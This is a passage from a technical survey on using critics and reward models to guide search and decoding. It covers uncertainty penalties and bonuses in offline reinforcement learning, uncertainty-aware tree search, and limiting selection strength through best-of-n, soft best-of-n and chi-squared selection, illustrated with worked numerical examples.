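Two methods use ensembles of critics to score partial solutions, and neither uses the plain minimum of the critics' scores, which worked in control. *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025), an earlier version of the *Robust Search* paper mentioned above, builds ten components into the last layer of an outcome value model. Each component starts with a fixed random term, which it learns to cancel during training. The components agree where training data are plentiful, because the random terms are nearly cancelled there, and disagree elsewhere. The search uses this disagreement to explore. With 16 solutions per grade-school problem, it reached 90.5% coverage, compared with 85.8% for ordinary guided search and 90.8% for repeated sampling.

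Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, use a softened minimum. Their weight for each critic is

weight ∝ reliability × exp(−score / β)

where a small network estimates the critic's reliability on the text at hand. It learns this from how well each critic predicted the success of sampled completions. A β near zero gives almost the plain minimum, and a large β gives an average weighted by reliability. They report more accurate scores and better search results on problems that combine text and images.

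The critics share part of the error that reweighting is meant to correct. Developers often train a critic on completions by a strong model and then use it to guide a weaker model, which is less likely to finish the solution. Every critic trained on those completions is too optimistic in the same way. Reweighting can lower a score only as far as the critics disagree. With equal reliabilities and β = 0.2, it cuts the average score of solution B from 0.63 to 0.35 in the first example, but only from 0.90 to 0.89 when the critics share the error. New completions by the weaker model would address the shared error more directly.

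Taking the minimum of the critics' scores creates two further difficulties specific to guided decoding. Yu and colleagues attribute many failures of guided search to critics that *underrate* promising paths, and taking the minimum lowers those scores further. It can also introduce the inconsistency that lets errors compound over a long text. Suppose two next tokens are equally likely, and one critic scores them at 0.8 and 0.2 while another scores them at 0.2 and 0.8. Both critics correctly score the text so far at 0.5, the average of their scores for the two continuations. The minimum is therefore 0.5 for the text so far, but only 0.2 for either continuation. Averaging the critics' scores avoids this problem because the average of consistent critics is also consistent.

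It is therefore uncertain whether the control result carries over to decoders that make hundreds of choices per response. A direct test would compare averaging the critics' scores with taking their minimum, both for critics that share pretraining and for critics pretrained separately. It would keep the base model and computing budget fixed and repeat the comparison at several block lengths. It should measure final accuracy as well as the critics' scores, because taking the minimum can make the scores look better calibrated without improving the choice.

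## Penalising or exploring what the critic is unsure of

A planner can also include the critics' disagreement in its score for each option. Subtracting the disagreement steers the search away from options the critics are unsure about, and adding it steers the search towards them. Control researchers use both approaches. Which is better depends largely on whether a bad option will be detected before it does harm.

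### Penalties when no new data can arrive

In *offline* reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and can't try anything out during training. If its dynamics model wrongly predicts a large reward for an unrecorded action, no new experience will correct the mistake. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, therefore make the agent pay for uncertainty. They adapted MBPO, the method of short rollouts described earlier, and trained the policy on the reward

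r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

where r̂ is the ordinary reward, u estimates the dynamics model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

If u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough, a policy's true return is at least as high as the penalised return the model predicts. When rewards lie between 0 and R, and u is the largest error in the predicted probability of any set of next states, λ = γR/(1 − γ) is large enough, because a wrong prediction can lose the agent at most all of its future reward. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, λ is 99, so an error of 0.01 subtracts 0.99 from the reward at that step, about as much as the largest possible reward. A penalty that severe would rule out most useful behaviour, so MOPO sets λ by experiment. For u, it uses an ensemble whose members each predict a mean and a spread for the next state, and takes the largest spread,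 which is not guaranteed to exceed the true error.

A second theorem shows what the penalty costs. If training finds the policy with the best penalised return, then for every other policy π

true return of the trained policy ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π)

where J(π) is the true return of π and U(π) is the total discounted uncertainty along the path the model predicts for it. The agent does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the model is accurate, but a large λ weakens the promise for everything else. The table gives an invented example with three policies.

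| Policy | Predicted return | Total uncertainty | True return | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 3 | Score at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the recorded behaviour | 50 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 47 | 45 |
| Improves on it | 80 | 10 | 80 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Exploits a model error | 120 | 40 | 10 | 120 | 0 | −80 |

Without a penalty, the agent picks the third policy and earns 10. At λ = 3 it picks the second and earns 80. At λ = 5 it copies the record and earns 50. Any λ between about 1.3 and 3.3 gives the best result here, but an agent that can't test its policies can't directly find that range.

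Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, replaced the sliding penalty with a threshold. If any two dynamics models in an ensemble predict next states that are too far apart, MOReL treats that state and action as unknown. Within the model, taking an unknown action leads to a terminal state with a low reward. The agent can then plan freely in the known region, where a policy's predicted return exceeds its true return by at most

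2γRα/(1 − γ)²

if the starting states are known and α is the largest model error in that region. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and α = 0.001, that is about 20, on a scale where the highest possible return is 100.

MOPO lets an agent cross a slightly uncertain region if the reward beyond it is large enough, while MOReL stops the agent at the edge of the known region. If MOReL's threshold is too strict, the known region shrinks to little more than the recorded behaviour, which restricts the agent as much as a large λ does in MOPO. In the MOReL paper's own tests, the method had the best results in 12 of the 20 combinations of task and data set.

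### Lowering the value of unseen actions

MOPO and MOReL both depend on a good estimate of uncertainty. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) avoided the need for one in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, usually called CQL. They added a term to the critic's training loss:

α [log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_data)]

The first part of the penalty is close to the highest value the critic gives to any action in the state, so training pushes that value down. The second part pushes up the value of the recorded action. Suppose the critic gives the recorded action a value of 1.0 and two unseen actions values of 3.0 and 0.5. The action at 3.0 gets 82% of the downward push, the recorded action 11% and the last one 7%. The penalty therefore falls mainly on the action a planner would choose, whether or not its value is known to be uncertain.

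With a large enough α, the critic's estimate of a policy's value is on average no higher than the true value. Kumar and colleagues compared predicted and actual returns on three sets of recordings of a hopping robot. CQL's predictions were 7 to 43 points too low. When they took the minimum of 20 critics, the predictions were still at least 2,000 points too high. Taking the minimum worked much better in MRS.Q, the ten-critic algorithm described in the last section, but that agent kept collecting data on the actions it chose. CQL often achieved two to five times the return of earlier offline methods, especially when the recorded data mixed several kinds of behaviour.

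*COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) combines this idea with a dynamics model. Its extra term is

β [average Q in model rollouts − average Q in the recorded data]

so training lowers the critic's values for imagined states and actions and raises them for real ones. Its developers argued that uncertainty estimates from deep networks are often unreliable. They tested it on two tasks that require behaviour missing from the record. In one, a simulated cheetah recorded while running has to learn to jump. In the other, a four-legged robot recorded while running straight ahead has to run at an angle. The figures for MBPO, which has no penalty, come from MOPO's tests on the same tasks.

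| Method | Jumping | Running at an angle |
|---|---|---|
| Best recorded episode | 1,809 | 2,312 |
| MBPO | 2,971 | 14 |
| CQL | 741 | 2,473 |
| MOReL | 3,229 | 2,660 |
| MOPO | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| COMBO | 5,309 | 2,777 |

Without a penalty, the agent failed almost completely at running at an angle. CQL did badly at jumping, probably because it trains only on recorded states and the record contains few good jumps. A large α makes this worse by pulling the policy further towards the recorded actions.

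CQL's penalty is easy to compute for text because the sum over actions runs over a language model's finite vocabulary. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a critic that reweights a language model's next tokens. But the penalty lowers the values of tokens missing from the data whether they are bad or merely rare.

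### The same uncertainty with opposite signs

An agent that can still collect data has a reason to seek out what it doesn't know. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *COPlanner*, built one that alternates between acting in the real environment and training its policy on imagined rollouts. Before each action, real or imagined, the policy proposes several candidates. An ensemble of dynamics models then predicts the next few steps after each one, and the planner computes

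score = sum of predicted rewards + α × sum of u

where u is the variance of the ensemble's predictions of the next state. In imagined rollouts α is negative, and in the real environment it is positive.

Suppose one action has a predicted reward of 5.0 and an uncertainty of 0.2, and another has a predicted reward of 4.8 and an uncertainty of 0.8. With α = −1 the scores are 4.8 and 4.0, so the planner picks the first action. With α = +1 they are 5.2 and 5.6, so it picks the second.

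The reversal makes sense because mistakes have different effects in the two phases. If the model is wrong in an imagined rollout, the policy trains on the error, whereas a real action produces an observation that corrects the model. Adding the predicted reward to the bonus also keeps the agent from spending time on uncertain but useless behaviour, such as falling over in new ways. The bonus affects only which action the agent takes. The policy trains on the actual reward, so it never learns to seek uncertainty for its own sake.

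Adding COPlanner to existing methods nearly doubled their sample efficiency (how much they learn from a given amount of real experience). Performance improved by 32.8% on Gym tasks, by 16.9% on Control Suite tasks where the agent gets direct readings of the robot's state, and by 9.6% on Control Suite tasks where it sees only images.

### Giving uncertain text a chance

As in offline learning, nothing a decoder writes will correct a fixed critic. But a draft does no harm until someone uses it, and a checker may be able to show whether the draft worked.

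A bonus or penalty for uncertainty should depend on *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, rather than *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcome itself. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Metrics for LLM Target-Aware Search*, by Guo, Tsai and Lin, distinguishes four kinds of uncertainty, including these two. If exactly half of the completions of a partial solution succeed, a perfect critic scores it 0.5, and that value is certain even though the outcome isn't. Another partial solution might score 0.5 only because the critic was trained on nothing like it. Exploring can uncover a much better value in the second case but not in the first.

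Yu and colleagues estimate the critic's uncertainty with the ten-component value model described in the last section. Their selection rule, Group Thompson Sampling, keeps each candidate with a probability roughly proportional to its chance of being the best. It draws a random critic from the range the components allow, scores all the candidates with that critic and keeps the top one, then repeats with new draws until it has enough candidates.

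Suppose Thompson sampling can draw from four whole critics. In order, they score one partial solution at 0.55, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.65, and another at 0.70, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.30. The first solution has both the higher average and the higher minimum, so if only one solution can be kept, either rule would always discard the second. Thompson sampling keeps the second solution a quarter of the time, when it draws the first critic, the only one that scores that solution higher.

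On GSM8K with Mistral 7B, this rule raised the search's coverage at 16 solutions almost to the level of repeated sampling, which generates far less text per finished solution. With a single solution, coverage is the same as accuracy, and exploring lowered it from 75.4% to 67.8%.

Ranking candidates by their average score plus a bonus for uncertainty did worse than ordinary guidance. A fixed bonus can fill every place in the beam with highly uncertain candidates, whereas Thompson sampling keeps a mixture. Some of Thompson sampling's benefit may therefore come from variety. In the earlier beam search experiment, a nearly uniform random draw, which used no estimate of uncertainty, also kept more valid paths than the critic's top eight. Comparing Thompson sampling with equally random selection would show how much the uncertainty estimates add.

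The first version of the work described the method as ineffective on MATH. The later version, *Robust Search with Uncertainty-Aware Value Models for Language Model Reasoning*, reports higher coverage on MATH as well.

### Scoring uncertain steps again

In *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) estimate uncertainty from an ordinary process reward model, without training an ensemble. They use dropout, which switches off a random 7–10% of the network's units on each pass, so the same text gets slightly different scores. They score it seven times and use the variance as the measure of uncertainty. In one example from MATH, the reward model gave 0.85 to a step with a calculation error and 0.76 to a correct step, but the variance was 0.032 for the wrong step and 0.001 for the correct one.

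Their search uses the variance to decide which steps to score again:

1. It divides the candidates into stable and uncertain ones, using a threshold on how much their scores vary.
2. It adds a bonus to each uncertain candidate's average score. If the result is no more than 0.04 below the best stable average, the candidate gets extra scoring passes.
3. It allocates new continuations to all candidates according to their average scores, with no bonus or penalty.

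At the fifth step of a solution, the bonus after seven passes is about 0.20, so an uncertain candidate is scored again if its average is within 0.24 of the best stable one. MOPO would lower the same candidate's score and might discard it. Song and colleagues want to keep steps that are correct but oddly phrased, which a reward model may score low only because they are unfamiliar. Extra scoring also adds little time, since generating one reasoning step in their set-up took as long as 18 scoring passes.

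But repeated scoring removes only the noise that dropout introduces. If the averages in the example stayed at 0.85 and 0.76, the wrong step would still get about 57% more continuations than the correct one.

Song and colleagues support the method with two results about how errors accumulate. In the first, each step has a probability ε of including text unlike the reward model's training data. If it does, the search picks the wrong candidate with probability at least ρ, and every wrong pick lowers the chance of success by at least Δ. The expected drop in the chance of success over T steps is therefore at least TερΔ. With ε = 0.2, ρ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.05, the expected drop for a 40-step solution is at least 0.2.

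The second result concerns a search that scores every candidate K_t times at step t, with a different random version of the reward model each time, and adds the bonus √(2 ln t / K_t) to the average. Apart from a constant, its expected loss is at most

2ε Σ √(2 ln t / K_t)

where the sum runs over the steps. If K_t grows at least in proportion to t, the loss grows roughly with √(T ln T) instead of T. This is the basis for the claim that accounting for uncertainty makes the accumulated loss, or *regret*, grow more slowly than the length of the solution.

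The claim depends on the strong assumption that the scores are unbiased, so that averaging over enough versions of the reward model gives the true value. This excludes any error that all the versions share. The bonus is the same for every candidate at a given step, so it doesn't change their order, and the theorem's improvement comes entirely from averaging more scores. The limit is also of little use for solutions of ordinary length. With ε = 0.2 and K_t = t, it is 2.8 after ten steps, but accuracy cannot fall by more than 1.

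The experimental results are better than the theory. Song and colleagues tested five base models with three reward models each, on 500 MATH problems and on AIME 2024. They matched the computing budgets, counting the extra scoring passes. One version of their method uses fixed settings, and in the other a small controller trained on MATH problems adjusts the settings during the search. DORA, the strongest competing method, spreads the search over distinct lines of reasoning. The table shows accuracy averaged over all 15 pairs of base and reward models and over budgets of 4 to 256 candidate paths.

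| Method | AIME 2024 | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 10.6% | 64.1% |
| Beam search | 10.6% | 64.6% |
| DORA | 13.6% | 68.8% |
| Uncertainty-aware, fixed settings | 15.9% | 70.6% |
| Uncertainty-aware, learned controller | 17.4% | 72.4% |

The version with the controller beat DORA for every pair of models on both tests. To test whether uncertainty explained the gain, Song and colleagues removed the dropout passes from the version with fixed settings. MATH accuracy fell by 2.1 to 6.8 points in three pairs, with the largest drop when the reward model and base model came from different families. But removing the passes also removed the averaging, so a search that averaged seven passes and ignored their variance might have kept much of the gain.

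### Checked and unchecked answers

COPlanner's use of uncertainty as both a penalty and a bonus suggests a rule for text. If a reliable check follows the search, a failed candidate wastes only the computation spent on it, so the search can explore candidates the critic is unsure of. If the system delivers its top-scored text unchecked, an overrated candidate can become the answer, so penalising uncertainty is safer.

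Suppose a search is left with two partial solutions. Several critics agree closely on A and disagree about B.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Uncertainty (standard deviation) | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Average minus uncertainty | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Average plus uncertainty | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Actual chance of success | 0.60 | 0.45 |

B's actual chance is well below its average score because of the optimizer's curse, which is stronger for candidates with noisy scores.

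If the system must return one unchecked answer, subtracting the uncertainty selects A, which succeeds 60% of the time, while the plain average and the optimistic score both select B, which succeeds 45% of the time.

Now suppose that the system can finish two solutions and that a checker recognises a correct answer. If A and B succeed or fail independently, finishing one of each succeeds with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.78. Finishing A twice could be better or worse than this. If A uses a method that either always works or never does, the second attempt adds nothing and the chance stays at 0.60. If the two completions of A succeed or fail independently, the chance is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. The second attempt should go to B only if a failure on A would lower A's chance of success below 0.45.

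A reliable check is therefore necessary for exploration to be worthwhile, but it isn't sufficient. There must also be reason to expect that more attempts along the familiar path will fail in the same way. This is more likely when the candidates are early choices of method than when they are two wordings of the same step.

The quality of the check matters too. If the same critics choose between the finished solutions and still prefer B, the system succeeds only 45% of the time, even though it also wrote a solution to A. Formal proofs and code with thorough tests come closest to the favourable case. A chatbot's reply to an open-ended question usually has no such check. An agent also has to stop exploring before any action it can't undo, whatever check comes afterwards.

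Pessimism makes results worse when the critics underrate unfamiliar text. If B's actual chance were 0.75, subtracting the uncertainty would lose 15 points. Yu and colleagues found that search often discards valid paths, which suggests that this problem is common enough to matter. A developer should therefore measure how often uncertain candidates succeed before deciding whether to add or subtract the uncertainty.

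### Errors the critic is sure about

Penalties and bonuses both depend on the uncertainty estimate being high where the critic is wrong. The members of an ensemble can share an error, and dropout is even more limited, because every pass uses the same trained weights with a few units missing. If a reward model has firmly learned that a confident tone goes with correct answers, switching off a tenth of its units probably won't change its score much.

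The form of the score can also hide errors. Many critics compute an unrestricted number and then squash it into a probability between 0 and 1. If dropout shifts that number with a standard deviation of 0.5, a score near 0.5 varies by about 0.12, but a score near 0.99 varies by only 0.005. A threshold on the variance would flag the score near 0.5 and pass the one near 0.99, even if the critic is equally unsure of both. Measuring the variation before squashing avoids this problem.

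*Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* (2026) tested a search that used a separate uncertainty model to predict where the critic, a process reward model, would be unreliable, and generated more continuations there. The predictions were accurate on new examples of the same kind as the training data, but they didn't improve the search. With instruction-tuned base models, it only matched beam search. With models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, it consistently did worse as the computing budget grew. The paper attributes this to search producing text unlike the training data of both the reward model and the uncertainty model, so that both fail in the same places.

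This result conflicts with Song and colleagues' gains, but they used the extra computation to rescore uncertain steps, not to write more continuations of them, and they tested only instruction-tuned models. Their gains therefore don't show that dropout would work for reasoning models, whose solutions are much longer.

A search that subtracts an uncertainty penalty also selects for errors in the penalty, because it tends to pick candidates whose uncertainty the penalty underestimates. In the earlier example of 16 candidates, where the score errors varied as much as the true values, the winner's true value averaged 1.25. Subtracting a penalty that is pure noise, with half the standard deviation of the score errors, lowers that average to 1.18. The penalty has to carry enough information to make up for this loss.

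Better measures of uncertainty may help. *CoT Entropy*, from *Uncertainty-Aware Step-Wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, is designed for reward models that write out their reasoning before judging a step, and it beat earlier uncertainty measures for such models. But a measure that works on ordinary solutions may not work on the ones a search selects. To test this, a developer can take the candidates that an intensive search scored highest, sort them by estimated uncertainty and complete each one many times. If the low-uncertainty candidates fall as far short of their scores as the high-uncertainty ones do, the estimate isn't detecting the errors that the search exploits, and changing the sign or size of its coefficient won't help.

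## Limiting how hard the decoder optimises the critic's score

An uncertainty penalty can't correct errors that the critic makes confidently. A developer who can't locate those errors can still weaken the search so that it finds fewer of them. The developer can make the decoder compare fewer candidates, make it choose among them less strictly, or penalise it for moving away from the base model. Each limit also reduces the improvement that an accurate critic would bring.

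### Restricting the planner in control

Planning with a lower discount factor, as Jiang and colleagues did, helps by shrinking the set of policies the planner might choose. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that other ways of shrinking the set help too. If a planner picks the policy that looks best in its learned model, its loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

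(value of the best policy − value of the best policy in the set) + 2 × (largest error in the model's value for any policy in the set)

Adding policies to the set can only lower the first term and raise the second. The set should therefore be small when the model is poor, and can be larger when the model is better.

One of their restrictions is to plan as if some actions will be random. A plan that exploits a flaw in the model often depends on an exact sequence of actions. If the agent has four actions and picks one at random 20% of the time, each step goes as planned with probability 0.85, and ten steps in a row go as planned only 20% of the time. A planner that accounts for this randomness prefers plans that still work after a few wrong moves. On small random decision problems like those of Jiang and colleagues, planning with a moderate amount of randomness earned the most reward, and the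 best amount fell as the data grew.

Arumugam and colleagues also restricted the size of the policy network. In Lunar Lander, where a simulated spacecraft has to land gently, they learned a dynamics model from 40,000 episodes and trained policies entirely inside it. Larger networks kept doing better in the learned model, but in the actual environment performance fell once the network had more than about 250 hidden units.

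Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, restricted the actions instead. They found that the critics of offline agents often give unrealistic values to actions missing from the record. In one test, two agents learned from the same data with the same algorithm, but only one of them had chosen the actions in that data. The other agent did much worse in every trial. Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), chooses each action in three steps:

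1. A generative model, trained to imitate the recorded actions, proposes n actions for the current state.
2. Another network adjusts each proposal by no more than a small, fixed amount.
3. The critic scores the adjusted actions, and the agent takes the best.

BCQ imitates the recorded data when it has one proposal and no adjustment, and approaches ordinary Q-learning when it has very many proposals and unlimited adjustment. On simulated robots, it was the only method tested that matched or beat the data-collecting policy on every task, even when that policy had acted at random 30% of the time. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) introduced a version for discrete actions, which outperformed earlier methods at learning Atari games from fixed data.

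Without the adjustment step, BCQ is best-of-n applied to each action, with the generative model as the base model. BCQ trains its generative model and critic on the same data, so the proposed actions resemble those in the critic's training data. A text critic may instead have been trained on another model's output, in which case even the base model's ordinary text can differ from the critic's training data.

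BCQ's main guarantee also helps little with text. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that, when transitions are deterministic, an idealised version of BCQ finds the best policy that takes only recorded actions, and that this policy does at least as well as the one that produced the data. Transitions in text generation are deterministic, but different texts never lead to the same state, so a decoder that took only recorded actions could only reproduce recorded texts.

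### How far selection moves the text

KL divergence from the base model is the usual measure of how strongly a decoder selects. Gao and colleagues used log n − (n − 1)/n as the divergence of best-of-n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound. For a base model with two equally likely answers, for example, best-of-16 has a divergence of 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. The formula is nearly exact when every response is rare. If the most likely response has a probability of one in a million, the error at n = 16 is less than 0.0005 nats.

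The table also includes the win rate and the *density-ratio coefficient*. The win rate is how often the critic scores the selected response above an ordinary one, and Beirami and colleagues showed that it is at most n/(n + 1) for best-of-n. The density-ratio coefficient is how many times more likely a response is under the decoder than under the base model, averaged over the responses the decoder returns. For best-of-n it is at most n²/(2n − 1).

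| Candidates | KL divergence, at most | Win rate, at most | Density-ratio coefficient, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 2.3 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 8.3 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 99% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 500 |

Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds less than one percentage point to the win rate, but it multiplies the coefficient by ten.

For the same computation, selecting block by block can move the text much further from the base model's distribution than selecting among complete responses. Beirami and colleagues proved that the upper limit on this divergence is the limit for one selection multiplied by the average number of blocks. Picking the best of 16 candidates at each of 20 blocks generates as much text as picking the best of 16 complete responses, but the divergence can reach 36.7 nats. Best-of-n would need about 2 × 10¹⁶ complete responses to reach the same divergence.

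The actual divergence is lower than the limit if the base model often writes the same block twice or the critic gives many blocks the same score. It comes close to the limit when the blocks are long and varied and their scores are distinct. The number of candidates is a poor guide to the strength of a search unless the number of selections is also known.

Divergence from the base model measures how much the result depends on the critic, so it matters in proportion to the critic's errors. A large divergence can be harmless if the critic is accurate. In the three-letter toy language, a decoder with exact values writes only valid strings of 100 letters, and it loses nothing by diverging 40.5 nats from the base model.

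### Tuning the strength of selection

Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways the true reward can change as selection gets stronger:

- It rises throughout, for example when higher-scoring responses are better at every level.
- It rises and then falls, because the critic overrates some of the top-scoring responses. This is reward hacking.
- It falls and then rises, which they call "reward grokking". A critic might prefer long wrong answers to short right ones, but prefer a complete proof to either. A few candidates would mostly turn up long wrong answers, while many would turn up the proof.
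- It falls throughout, for example when higher-scoring responses are worse at every level.

These four shapes cover every case in which average quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. More complicated errors can make it change direction more than once.

True reward can start to fall after only a few samples. Suppose that a response's true reward equals its score rank, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, except that the top-scoring 5% of responses are worthless. A response sampled without guidance then has an average true reward of 0.45. Best-of-4 raises this to 0.62, but best-of-16 lowers it to 0.39, which is worse than no guidance even though the critic ranks the other 95% of responses perfectly.

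A developer who suspects this kind of error can reduce n or make the selection softer. *Soft best-of-n* draws n responses and returns one at random, with

probability ∝ exp(λ × score)

At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues also propose *best-of-Poisson*, which draws a random number of candidates and returns the highest-scoring one. When scores are uniformly distributed, this method's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same average score.

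Their tuning method, HedgeTune, chooses n or λ from a sample of responses that have both a proxy score and a true reward. It converts the proxy scores to ranks and looks for the setting at which the true reward stops rising. For soft best-of-n, this is the λ at which rank and true reward are uncorrelated among the selected responses. λ should go up if the higher-ranked responses still have higher true rewards, and down if they have lower ones.

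In the experiment with deliberately miscalibrated scores described earlier, tuned soft best-of-n achieved a true reward about 10% higher than best-of-n with about 50 or more candidates, even when only the top-scoring 5% of responses had miscalibrated scores. Khalaf and colleagues also trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Whenever true reward would otherwise have declined, tuning prevented it. When a reward model conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the scores.

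HedgeTune needs true-reward labels, which could come from people or from a stronger and more expensive model. Khalaf and colleagues point out that a developer has to collect them only once. But the outcome of best-of-1,000 depends mainly on responses in the top 0.1% of the critic's scores, and a sample of 1,000 labelled responses contains on average only one of these. HedgeTune also assumes that the true reward has a single turning point. It is safer to use the same labels to estimate the true reward at every setting and choose the setting with the highest estimate.

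### What a given reward error allows

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any selection rule can do with an imperfect reward model. They measure a decoder by its *regret*, or how far its average true reward falls below a better target policy's. Their limit on performance depends on ε², the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's own responses, and C, the target policy's density-ratio coefficient. If the base model solves a problem one time in 16 and the target policy draws only from its correct solutions, every correct solution becomes 16 times likelier and C is 16.

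They proved that for any decoder that works by sampling and scoring responses, there are cases in which

regret ≥ ¼ √(C ε²)

for any C of 16 or more that some policy can reach. With C = 16 and ε² = 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, the regret is at least 0.1. No selection rule can promise better than this, even with unlimited computation. The result concerns the worst case, so the loss on a particular prompt may be smaller. Doing better in the worst case requires a more accurate reward model or a base model that writes good responses more often.

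Best-of-n can do considerably worse than this limit, because a small average error can hide a few large ones. A reward model with ε² = 0.0001 could be right about almost everything and overrate one response in 10,000 by a full point. Best-of-10,000 will often draw such a response and return it. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues' guarantee for best-of-n is

regret ≤ C/n + √(n ε²)

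when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The first term falls with n because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second rises because a larger sample also reaches rarer and larger errors. With C = 16 and ε² = 0.0001, the bound is lowest at about n = 217, where it is 0.22. At n = 16 and at n = 10,000 it is about 1, which guarantees nothing. The best possible rule has a bound of √(Cε²), or 0.04. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which best-of-n really does decline like this.

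For problems whose answers are simply right or wrong, best-of-n is close to optimal if n is well chosen. A target policy can make every correct answer more likely by the same factor, so a moderate n is enough to find one. Best-of-n falls short of the best possible rule when the target policy makes a few responses more likely by a factor far above C, which is only an average.

### Chi-squared selection

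Huang and colleagues' own rule, inference-time pessimism, maximises

average score − β × (C − 1)/2

where C is now the coefficient of the decoder itself. The quantity (C − 1)/2 is the chi-squared divergence from the base model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The decoder works in four steps:

1. Draw N responses from the base model and score them.
2. Find the threshold t at which the average of max(0, score − t)/β over these responses is 1.
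3. Draw new responses and accept each one with probability max(0, score − t)/(R − t), where R is the highest possible score.
4. Return the first accepted response, or an ordinary one if none of N draws passes.

Suppose four responses score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, with R = 1 and β = 0.2. The threshold is 0.4, and the acceptance probabilities are 83%, 33%, 17% and 0%. The next table compares the responses' relative chances under three rules.

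| Rule | Score 0.9 | Score 0.6 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft best-of-4, λ = 5 | 72% | 16% | 10% | 2% |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.2 | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |

With only four candidates, the soft and chi-squared rules look much alike. They differ more when a bad response is very rare and the decoder can draw enough candidates to find it.

With a very large number of candidates, soft best-of-n becomes the exact solution for a KL penalty of strength β = 1/λ. Suppose ordinary responses score 0.5, but one response in a million is worthless and scores 1. At β = 0.04, the KL rule multiplies the odds of the worthless response by e^12.5, or about 270,000, and returns it 21% of the time. The chi-squared rule with the same β makes it only 13.5 times more likely, and returns it about 13 times in a million.

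A limit on KL divergence would have done little to reveal the problem. The KL rule's divergence from the base model is only 2.4 nats here, about the maximum for best-of-29, yet best-of-29 would return the worthless response at most 29 times in a million. The density-ratio coefficient differs much more, at about 45,000 for the KL rule and 15 for best-of-29. The policies in Kwa and colleagues' catastrophic case also have a tiny KL divergence and can have a huge coefficient.

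The coefficient C is the right quantity to limit because, together with the critic's mean squared error ε² on the base model's responses, it bounds the critic's average error on the responses a decoder returns. By a standard inequality, that average is at most √(Cε²), whichever responses the errors fall on. KL divergence and ε² alone give no similar guarantee. The bound requires a finite mean squared error, which errors with very heavy tails don't have.

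A chi-squared penalty also needs fewer draws than a KL penalty when applied by rejection sampling. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, it needs on the order of 20, compared with up to about e²⁰, or 485 million, for KL.

With the right β, the rule's regret is of the same order as the best possible, √(Cε²). Choosing that β requires knowing C and ε, but a poor choice does less harm than a poor choice of n. For any fixed β, the guarantee holds however many responses, N, the decoder draws. Performance that is better than the guarantee can still fall as N grows.

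Huang and colleagues tested the rule on GSM8K with Phi-3-Mini as the base model. They generated 20,000 responses to each problem and simulated each method by resampling from them. With the weakest reward model, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the chi-squared rule's accuracy kept rising. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy over an ordinary response, with a budget of 8,192 candidates.

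| Reward model | Best-of-n | Chi-squared rule |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 ± 1.1 | +0.9 ± 0.9 |
| Gemma, 2B | +4.1 ± 1.1 | +5.6 ± 0.9 |
| Llama, 3B | +12.1 ± 1.0 | +12.0 ± 0.9 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | +13.1 ± 1.0 | +12.4 ± 0.9 |

The chi-squared rule prevented the harm that the weakest reward model did under best-of-n, but gained little from that model. With the two largest reward models, it did not help. Across all three problem sets, including MATH, the chi-squared rule had the higher average in eight of twelve comparisons, though many of the differences were within the noise. The comparison also favours the rule, because Huang and colleagues used the best β in each case but kept n fixed at 8,192. They expected small differences on problems with right and wrong answers, and suggest that grading whole proofs might show larger ones.

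The rule selects among complete responses. If a decoder selects block by block instead, the coefficients multiply and the rule's protection weakens quickly. Choosing the better of two candidates gives a coefficient of up to 1.33, but doing so at each of 20 blocks gives a total of up to 315. Keeping the total at 8.3, the coefficient for best-of-16, would require a coefficient below about 1.11 at each block, which allows hardly any selection.

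### Keeping to text the reward model knows

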